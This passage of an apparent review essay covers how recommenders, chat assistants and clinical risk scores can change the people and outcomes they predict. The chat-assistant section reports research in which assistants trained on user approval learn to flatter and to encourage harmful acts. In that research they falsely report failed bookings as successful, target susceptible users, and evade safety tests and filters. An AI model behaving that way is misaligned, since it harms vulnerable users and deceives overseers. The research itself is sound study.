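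In the same model, competition between two firms with interchangeable services can reduce each firm's power to zero if neither may use a rule that loses money. Hardt and colleagues also considered many firms that share the same loss and divide the power evenly. As the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches the model that would be stable for a monopolist. If the firms colluded, they would instead choose the monopolist's optimal model. Competition can therefore discourage steering even if every firm tries to optimize for it.

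### Rearranging search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power over web searches without a search company's help. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension that could change the results pages of their ordinary Google and Bing searches before they became visible. For each new search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes.

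Over five months, from September 2023 to January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. Nearly 99% were on Google. When Google's top result stayed in first place, it got 43% of clicks. Moving it down one place cut this to 24%, and moving it down two places cut it to about 16%. On pages that normally had a shopping box, the top result got 66% fewer clicks when it was moved down one place and the usual advertisements and boxes were shown than when it came first with neither above it.

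The experiment was modelled on a competition case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own price-comparison service in search results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues worked through an example in which a rival comparison site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, most of them while it ranks first or second. They estimated that Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic with small changes to the results page.

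Whichever result the extension put first usually got the most clicks. Each tested order was therefore close to stable, and an engineer who looked only at which result got the most clicks would have concluded that the order in use was right. The results still differed in quality, since Google's own first choice did better at the top than the results that replaced it.

This is strong evidence that ranking changes behaviour, although the participants were people the researchers knew or could reach by email, not a representative sample. It doesn't show that anyone's interests changed. The analysis assumes that rearranging the results of one search has no effect on the next, so the experiment wasn't designed to detect a lasting change.

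### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, the social network X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that reordered posts and added others. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. The main sample was 4,965 people.

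The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Affective polarization means feeling warmer towards one's own party than towards the other.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | no significant effect |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | no significant effect |
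| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | no significant effect |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Among people who had used the chronological feed before, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. Prior users of the chronological feed made up only about a quarter of the sample. They had chosen the less common feed themselves, so they may have differed from other users in ways the survey did not measure.

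The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, so they would have kept seeing the posts even with the algorithm turned off. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had not.

Gauthier and colleagues think this helps explain a set of null results from the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. If an algorithm has already changed whom people follow, switching it off doesn't undo that change. This also makes the proposed penalties on preference shift harder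 to apply, because a company can't find out what users would "naturally" want just by turning its recommender off for a few weeks.

The experiment shows that the algorithm changed both behaviour and opinions, but not that the new opinions made users easier to serve. Engagement may have risen simply because people preferred the algorithmic feed, where posts averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed.

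The experiment also does not show that training rewarded the algorithm for changing users' opinions. An algorithm that selects posts likely to get reactions could favour conservative activists even if it gained nothing from the opinions they spread. A platform's owner could also want to promote such posts, and Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects depend on the owner's preferences.

### Reranking feeds from outside

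Other researchers have used browser extensions to test their own rankings. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them up or down the feed. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, reports that people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, while people who saw more felt about two points cooler.

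In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment on Facebook, Reddit and X. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' usual rankings or to one of five alternatives, and collected data for six months around the same election. One alternative ranked compassionate and well-reasoned posts higher, and insults and outrage lower. Another added news from 95 outlets with varied political views.

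Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100, which would undo roughly two and a half years of the average rise in the United States. The two rankings described above each had a statistically significant effect, of 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues found no significant effects on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

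The polarization result would be weak by itself. It was one of ten main outcomes and was significant at the 5% level, and ten independent tests at that level would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time. It is more convincing because all five estimates point in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues found an effect of similar size. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones, so the same change by a platform might have a larger effect.

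Both experiments show how a ranking can change attitudes, but not how the platforms' own rankings were changing them, because the researchers tested other members of F. The results for time spent also bear on whether polarized people are easier to serve, as the simulated users of Kasirzadeh and Evans were. The alternative rankings reduced daily active time by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 minutes on X. If less polarized people were always harder to engage, use should have fallen on all three platforms, unless the new posts were attractive enough to make up for it. The experiment can't separate these two effects, because it changed the feed and the people at the same time.

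Outsiders with a browser extension increased desktop use of X while making users slightly less hostile to each other. This is mild evidence that the platform's training had not already found every way to hold people's attention. However, X may have been optimizing for something other than desktop use, such as advertising revenue or use on phones.

### One video and eight weeks of recommendations

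Results for video recommendation are similarly mixed. According to Gauthier and colleagues, earlier studies of YouTube's algorithm found little evidence of filter bubbles. On Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, researchers paid some users to turn personalization off for four weeks and others to stop using the app. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) reports that people who had turned personalization off used Douyin less afterwards, while those who had stopped using it returned to their usual level. Opinion polarization did not change in either group. The lower use suggests that personalization had helped sustain a habit, but the people who turned it off also came to think worse of the app, perhaps because it was duller without personalization.

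The closest evidence on whether influence makes people easier to serve comes from an experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. For about a week in 2022, the platform promoted short clips in which celebrities told viewers that it was late and they should sleep. For a random tenth of users, it raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 and 5 a.m. until one clip had appeared in the user's feed.

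Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 others. Only 18% of the first group and 2% of the second had a reminder in their feed. Even so, the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% across the whole group, and total use by 2.18%. In the eighth week after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher, but the effect on total use had disappeared. As expected, users who never opened the app at night showed no effect.

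For the people the campaign reached, the estimated increase equals 93% of the average user's late-night viewing, which is remarkable for one clip of under thirty seconds in a feed of about 400 videos a day. Those people were already up late, so the increase was presumably smaller relative to their own usual viewing, but it is still large enough to need replication.

For the next eight weeks, the platform also gave a larger share of users' feeds to games, sports and other subjects popular with celebrity fans, and a smaller share to books, cars and farming. Users watched a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category, so by this measure they had become easier to serve.

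That could be because the users had changed or because the recommender had learned more about them. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had learned more. The platform had been showing some people too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, they say, and people's responses to the clip corrected the mistake. The share of recommendations that people watched rose about as much for unrelated subjects as for related ones, whereas it should have risen most for related subjects if the clips had worked as advertisements and given people a taste for celebrities. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't cover, stayed the same, so people had probably not become fonder of the platform in general.

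The argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a general increase in willingness to watch. A new habit of staying up late would also help explain why late-night use stayed higher after the effect on total use had faded. Giving both groups the same reference recommender afterwards, with no access to data from the campaign, would help separate these explanations.

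The experiment also shows why an effect is poor evidence of a purpose. The campaign's designers wanted people to watch less at night, but people watched more. The recommender's ordinary objective favoured viewing, since it scored videos by predicted watch time, likes and shares, weighted according to the company's business goals. But the recommender could have increased viewing just by matching videos to viewers better, without any reward for changing what people wanted.

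### What would show that training sought the change

Knowing the training objective would help, especially whether a recommendation gets credit for clicks that come days or weeks later. Some of this information is public. Spotify and Pinterest have described systems that reward long-term use, and X published source code a few months before the 2023 experiment. An objective can show an incentive to change people, but not that the trained system acts on it. To establish that, an investigator would need the company's internal test results, including those for versions it rejected, and its reasons for rejecting them. Some platform experiments have leaked, and Stray and colleagues cite them as one reason to expect that other rankings could reduce polarization.

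The most direct evidence would come from comparing how far users' tastes drift under different objectives, but none of the field studies above includes such a comparison by a platform. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a similar controlled experiment, conducted away from a live platform. The experiment varied whether a ranking rewarded engagement and whether it was personalized. Combining the two increased polarization and the consumption of extreme content.

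Tastes are harder to measure than clicks. Netflix's researchers used a model that infers a person's preferences from their viewing history and lets those preferences vary over time. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* explains that this design can handle a very large number of users without storing a separate set of preferences for each. But if someone watches three crime dramas and the model then predicts a fourth, the viewer may have acquired the taste or had it all along. A Douyin trial registered for 2025, *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, simply asks people which video topics they prefer.

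A platform could combine these methods by randomly assigning new users to a recommender trained only on immediate clicks or to one trained on months of engagement, with the same videos available to both. After several months, it would ask both groups about their interests and switch them to the same reference recommender. If users of the recommender trained on months of engagement had moved further towards tastes that are easy to serve, that would be good evidence that the training objective had favoured the change. If both groups had moved equally far, the longer horizon would not be the cause, and the drift could be a side effect of recommending things at all.

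## Chat assistants trained on users' approval

Video platforms have to infer what people think of a recommendation from clicks and viewing time, but users of ChatGPT and similar chat assistants can rate an answer directly with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can use these ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes answers like the approved ones more likely. The assistant is then scored on the user's judgement, which its own answers can influence.

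In an invented example, people ask an assistant about their business plans, and they approve of 50% of frank criticisms and 70% of compliments. Training for approval moves the assistant from criticism to compliments, which raises its approval rate by 20 points without changing anyone's standards. After months of compliments, the same people approve of 80% of them. If the data are defined as how each user would rate each possible answer, the first 20 points come from learning, however bad the advice is, and only the extra ten come from steering.

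An assistant can also influence a user within one conversation. If it talks someone into a plan in its first answer, they may rate its second answer more highly, even if the effect wears off by the next day. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) use "feedback gaming" to mean getting approval by exploiting flaws in how people give it. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as to a person's values, and describe their own results as gaming.

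### Simulated users who reward bad answers

Williams and colleagues trained assistants in four simulated settings:

- **Therapy.** A user describes a harmful urge, such as drinking or stealing, and gives a high rating if the assistant encourages it.
- **Booking.** The assistant tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails. The user can't see this and tends to give a low rating if the assistant mentions the error.
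- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their ratings later in the conversation.
- **Politics.** A user asks a question that reveals their political views, and rates agreement highly.

The assistant was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training had made it behave well in almost all of these situations. Another language model played the user and rated the answers from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need two answers to the same question. The updated assistant produced the conversations for the next round, and training continued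 until ratings levelled off.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy assistant encouraged drug use, violence and theft. It told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that selling the pharmacy's medication was a clever plan, and explained how to avoid detection. The booking assistant claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, and the political assistant agreed with even the most extreme views. Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large, also learned harmful behaviour.

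The assistants gained approval in different ways. The therapy and politics users already wanted agreement, and the assistant learned through training to agree with them. The booking assistant gained approval by hiding the error, and sometimes by casting doubt on whether the user should book at all. The advice assistant gained approval by changing what users did. It learned to leave out the drawbacks of the harmful action, so more users took that action, and their later ratings rose.

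### Singling out susceptible users

Many real people would rate a therapist more highly for discouraging a harmful urge. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into a susceptible group, described in notes to the assistant as gullible or too dependent on it, and a group described as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

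Being rare does little to protect susceptible users if the assistant can recognise them. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer gains g rating points with each of them and loses l points with anyone else. If the assistant can't tell users apart, giving everyone the harmful answer raises the average rating only when 0.02g is greater than 0.98l, so g must be more than 49 times l. If it can recognise susceptible users, it can give the harmful answer only to them, and any gain raises the average because the other 98% still get the answers they prefer.

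The assistant can also learn whom to target from a clue unrelated to gullibility. In a follow-up where half of the users were susceptible, the notes differed only in favourite colour. The assistant learned to behave harmfully with people who liked red and properly with people who liked blue, and it learned this faster than it had learned to target gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the assistant more careful. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, so the assistant could identify susceptible users only from their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

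Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. Williams and colleagues found that the assistant trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery). A company will miss the problem if its tests leave out the clues that the assistant uses to identify susceptible users.

The assistant's written reasoning was also unreliable. When the researchers asked one of the trained therapy assistants to reason before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

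### Safety training and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up three quarters of the total. But it improved the assistant's scores on the standard tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

The researchers also used a larger model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions, including one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

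In the booking setting, the filter backfired. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talked people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this, although it could see the failed bookings and had been told that hiding errors was deception. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the assistant still became harmful by learning from borderline ones.

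Like the overseer in *MONA*, such a filter can block only the influence it detects. It may also make the remaining influence harder to find, because training still rewards whatever gets past the judge.

These results are limited because the users were simulated. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and the simulation largely determined what pleased the users. Williams and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic for a booking tool to always fail, or for harmful actions to improve later ratings. They set out to show that manipulation can emerge, not how often it would. Their best reply is the 2% result, since manipulation by a real assistant would require only a few users who reward bad advice and some way to recognise them.

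The simulation could not show lasting change in a user because every conversation began with a new user. Most conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon makes manipulation worse.

### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has tested this kind of training on the public. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can give an answer a heart, and about one answer in a thousand gets one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a million examples to train a model to predict hearts. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on those predictions, along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety.

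In a live test, a version of the assistant that gave predicted hearts a small weight in training got 9.7% more hearts than one that gave them none. A version with three times that weight got 28% more. The answers became more cheerful, but their scores for helpfulness and safety fell. With too much weight on hearts, the model began to repeat sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often use a heart to end a chat on a warm note, so the model probably got more hearts by triggering this existing habit. The test didn't measure whether users' tastes had changed.

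Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. A reward for immediate reactions can therefore also favour answers that bring people back, even though the reward covers only the current conversation.

According to OpenAI, its withdrawn GPT-4o update also used a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update included changes to the model's memory and more recent data as well. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

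OpenAI's other tests did not catch this before release. The model generally did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations required before a release measured sycophancy. The company was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that work part of its release process. Its safety tests focused mainly on harm by malicious users, whereas this model was harming people who had asked for ordinary advice.

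OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain models early.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This change should discourage flattery that people later regret. But rewarding long-term satisfaction can also reward lasting changes that make people easier to satisfy, as it did for the simulated recommenders.

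These details still suggest that the model flattered users' existing tastes, since OpenAI did not report measuring whether users' opinions or standards had changed. The model may have changed some users, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that training rewarded it for doing so.

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) say that human feedback still plays a central role after a model's initial training. Developers now often combine it with synthetic data generated from written principles. The companies' descriptions of their training aren't detailed enough to show how much weight users' ratings carry in today's assistants.

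Sharma and colleagues also found that real ratings can reward worrying answers. They used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe risks were rare, and the most common, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

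This doesn't prove that the risky answers caused the higher ratings, since people who want to hand over a decision may rate more generously. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Such users are not necessarily susceptible in the sense that Williams and colleagues simulated, but some might be.

### Whether agreeable assistants change people

Experiments with real people can measure changes that ratings don't. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with an assistant instructed either to affirm their actions or to disapprove of them. After eight exchanges, people whose assistant had agreed with them felt more strongly that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point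 less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The same people rated the agreeable assistant's answers 9% higher and said they were more likely to use it again. Training on their ratings would therefore have favoured the assistant that made them less willing to reconcile.

The comparison exaggerates the effect of agreement alone because the other assistant disapproved. Part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral assistant because people often took neutral answers as approval. They also measured people's intentions immediately after a single conversation, not what they later did.

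Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared an ordinary assistant with no assistant and got a very different result. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest or how much to give away. They first said which way they were leaning, and then some of them discussed the choice with an AI. The assistant gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, yet the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the assistant would drive these participants apart.

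This is probably because the assistant was informative as well as agreeable. It made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. When the researchers instructed it to be more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it still didn't leave them further apart than they would have been without an assistant.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found more harm from a default chatbot when 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. The default chatbot held back discovery about as much as one told to confirm people's guesses, while people who saw unbiased examples found the rule nearly five times as often. An assistant that mostly offers supporting evidence may do little harm when a decision has several familiar arguments on each side, but a lot when the user needs a counterexample.

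The studies also differ on how much agreement people want. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, one had no special instructions, and two were deliberately sycophantic. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version and 9% for the most sycophantic one.

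People rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful. But they didn't rate the deliberately sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants even found extra sycophancy less useful and less enjoyable. Ordinary models may already be about as agreeable as most people like. If so, further training on ratings would not necessarily make them more agreeable, but it could still undo attempts to make them franker.

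Which assistant Naveed and Fain's participants used had no significant effect on how often they changed their opinions. Confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the accuracy-first assistant and 4% with the ordinary one, but the evidence for an overall difference was borderline after the researchers corrected for testing multiple outcomes. The study also can't separate the effect of agreement from that of tone, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first assistant disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

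These experiments were all too short to show whether people become easier to please. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants either had twelve conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or were in a control group with no assistant.

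By the end of the trial, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between those two ratings was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral assistant. The sycophantic assistant's users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on intellectual humility or on how people rated themselves against the average person. They don't report whether the changes lasted afterwards.

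People's ratings of the assistants over the three weeks come closest to a test of steering. Users of the sycophantic assistant felt more understood from the start, and this feeling grew faster than it did among users of the neutral one. The assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations, so it can't have improved by getting to know them. The users' responses had changed, perhaps through familiarity or growing trust. But they didn't find the conversations more helpful over time, nor did their mood afterwards improve. A developer that rewarded the assistant for making people feel understood would therefore have rewarded it for the change in its users, which wouldn't have happened if the reward were based on helpfulness.

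## A clinical risk score that makes itself true

Training on ratings can reward a chat assistant for changing its users. A hospital's risk score may get no such reward, because engineers fit it once to records from before it was used. The score can still harm patients by changing who gets treated, and that harm can make it look more accurate.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre. Palliative radiotherapy has side effects, so the centre wants to give it to fewer people with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and reserves the therapy for patients with the best predictions. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But they are the patients who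 would benefit, because fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than the slow-growing ones the centre still treats, where it doesn't help.

### More deaths and better accuracy

In an example with invented numbers, the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. In the slow group, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. In the fast group, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. The centre used to treat everyone but now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%.

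The table includes the AUC, the usual measure of a score's "discrimination", or how well it separates patients with different outcomes. Here, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| | Predicted survival, fast group | Actual survival, fast group | Deaths among all 200 | AUC | Squared loss |
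|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old records, everyone treated | 40% | 40% | 100 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Score in use | 40% | 20% | 120 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Score retrained on the new data | 20% | 20% | 120 | 0.71 | 0.20 |

Twenty more people die, and both measures of accuracy improve. The retrained score is also stable, because it predicts 20% survival for the fast group, the centre withholds treatment, and 20% survive. Retraining only fitted the score to the data and did not select for this result over any other.

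A different threshold can make the harm even harder to notice. Suppose centres treat anyone whose predicted survival is above 30%. A centre that has always treated the fast group predicts 40% survival, so it keeps treating them and 40% survive. A centre that has never treated them predicts 20%, so it keeps withholding treatment and 20% survive. Both scores are stable and perfectly calibrated, like the honest forecasts of 10% and 90% for the bank, and neither centre can tell from its records that the other result was possible.

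*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical example with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The score gives 9% to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO. More of them die, and the retrained score gives them 0%. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't find out.

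### What a change in accuracy can reveal

To work out when this happens, van Amsterdam and colleagues considered two kinds of patient. Doctors had previously treated either all of these patients or none of them. Under the new policy, doctors treat only those whose predicted chance of the outcome is above a threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. The outcome can be good, such as survival, or bad, such as a heart attack.

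They proved that the AUC will not fall if the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, however good or bad the score was on the old records. Patients are worse off if the policy takes a helpful treatment away from a group or gives a group a harmful one. The cancer centre meets both conditions, since radiotherapy never lowers survival and the centre took it away from the people it helped.

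Such a policy changes only one group's treatment. A higher AUC means the two groups' outcomes have moved further apart. So either the group with the better prognosis has improved or the group with the worse prognosis has deteriorated, and the old policy determines which.

| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
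| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and a policy could harm patients while raising the AUC even without extreme treatment effects. The table is less general, because real doctors rarely treat everyone or no one, and a score usually sorts patients into more than two groups.

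Calibration is more informative than the AUC here. The cancer centre's first score predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% survived, so a calibration check would have shown the error. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that if a score is calibrated both on the old records and after deployment, then either each group gets the same treatment as before, or the treatment makes no difference to the group whose care changed. They conclude that such a score is useless for deciding treatment.

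However, researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination, and retraining removes the warning. The centre's second score is calibrated both on the data it was fitted to and in use. It has changed nothing, but only compared with a policy that was already causing 20 deaths.

They recommend testing the score like a treatment, in a cluster-randomized trial. Some caregivers, chosen at random, get access to the score and others don't, and the researchers compare how the two groups of patients fare. In the invented example, 40% of patients would survive where doctors used the score and 50% where they didn't. The table is meant only for diagnosing scores that hospitals adopted without such a test. Trials are expensive and can take years, and Balcarcel and colleagues point out that the score may be out of date by then.

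"Harm" in this analysis refers only to the predicted outcome. A patient may reasonably prefer a shorter life without the side effects of radiotherapy, but can't make that choice well if the predicted benefit is wrong.

### Withdrawing life support after cardiac arrest

Many people whom doctors resuscitate from cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If the doctors see no chance of recovery, most American families choose to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Hans, a 62-year-old whose doctors and family make this choice after tests suggest severe brain damage. The decision may be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake.

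*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which affect only how the predicted outcome comes about. If Hans would have died anyway, his prognosis was operative, but his medical record would look the same in either case.

*Self-fulfilling prophecies and machine learning in resuscitation science* (De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2022) identifies several ways machine learning can make this problem worse. A model can learn doctors' mistaken pessimism if it doesn't account for their treatment decisions, many of which are missing from the data. The model and the doctors may then reinforce each other's errors, and the model can add errors of its own. Even a prognosis that was once correct can become self-fulfilling when medicine improves.

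Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations*, tried to estimate how many patients might have recovered. They studied 2,391 comatose patients at one American centre, 1,431 of whom had died after withdrawal of life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. Groups drawn from 38 international experts reviewed each of these deaths and estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued.

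In 64% of cases, at least one expert put that chance at 1% or more, which is a low bar because a single optimist is enough to meet it. All the experts on a case put it at 1% or more in 16% of cases, and at 10% or more in only 18 of 1,431 cases. But the experts may also have been too pessimistic, because they knew that the patients had died and had gained their experience in a field where withdrawal hides mistakes.

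A centre that usually observed patients for at least seven days found less cause for concern. *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation after cardiac arrest* reports that some patients there stayed on life support despite poor test results, and that none of these patients made an unexpected late recovery. At the American centre, half of the withdrawals of life support for a poor neurological prognosis came within 76 hours of the arrest. Waiting longer may prevent many mistakes, although the patients who stayed on life support were not a random sample of those with poor results.

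*Time to Awakening and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies after Cardiac Arrest* (Elmer, Kurz and colleagues, 2023) used data on 1,254 patients to compare two ways of modelling those who died after life support was withdrawn, whose chances of recovery are unknown. One model counted these patients as people who would never have woken. The other treated their later chances of waking as unknown. The first was systematically more pessimistic about patients who were likely to have life support withdrawn. The models also differed in their statistical form, so the treatment of these deaths may not explain the whole difference.

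Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, tried ten ways of labelling these deaths, some based on past decisions and others on the experts' estimates. The resulting models did about equally well on patients whose outcomes were known. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%. A hospital using the usual accuracy tests would have had no good reason to prefer either model, even though the choice could decide whether a patient's treatment continued.

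*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting accuracy for patients whose outcome is known and, separately, agreement with experts for patients whose outcome isn't. Training the paper's model to agree more with the experts generally made it less accurate on known outcomes. Separate reporting makes this trade-off visible, but it can't show whether the experts were right.

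### Scores that prevent what they predict

Conversely, a useful score can look inaccurate because it helps doctors prevent the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe one that identifies patients with sepsis who are likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the blood pressure never drops, and the score seems too high.

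Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a ward has 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients. Without early treatment, 40 of the high-risk patients and 15 of the low-risk patients develop low blood pressure. Doctors then start using the score and give early treatment to anyone with a predicted risk above 30%, which cuts the high-risk cases from 40 to 10. Total cases fall from 55 to 25, but the score's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.44, which is worse than chance. A hospital that judged the score by its accuracy might withdraw it.

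Retraining could do the same damage. The new data show a 10% risk for the high-risk patients and 15% for the others, so the retrained score rates the high-risk patients as the safer group. Doctors no longer treat them early, and 40 again develop low blood pressure. The next retraining restores the warning, and the one after removes it. No score is stable at this threshold, unlike the cancer centre's harmful score.

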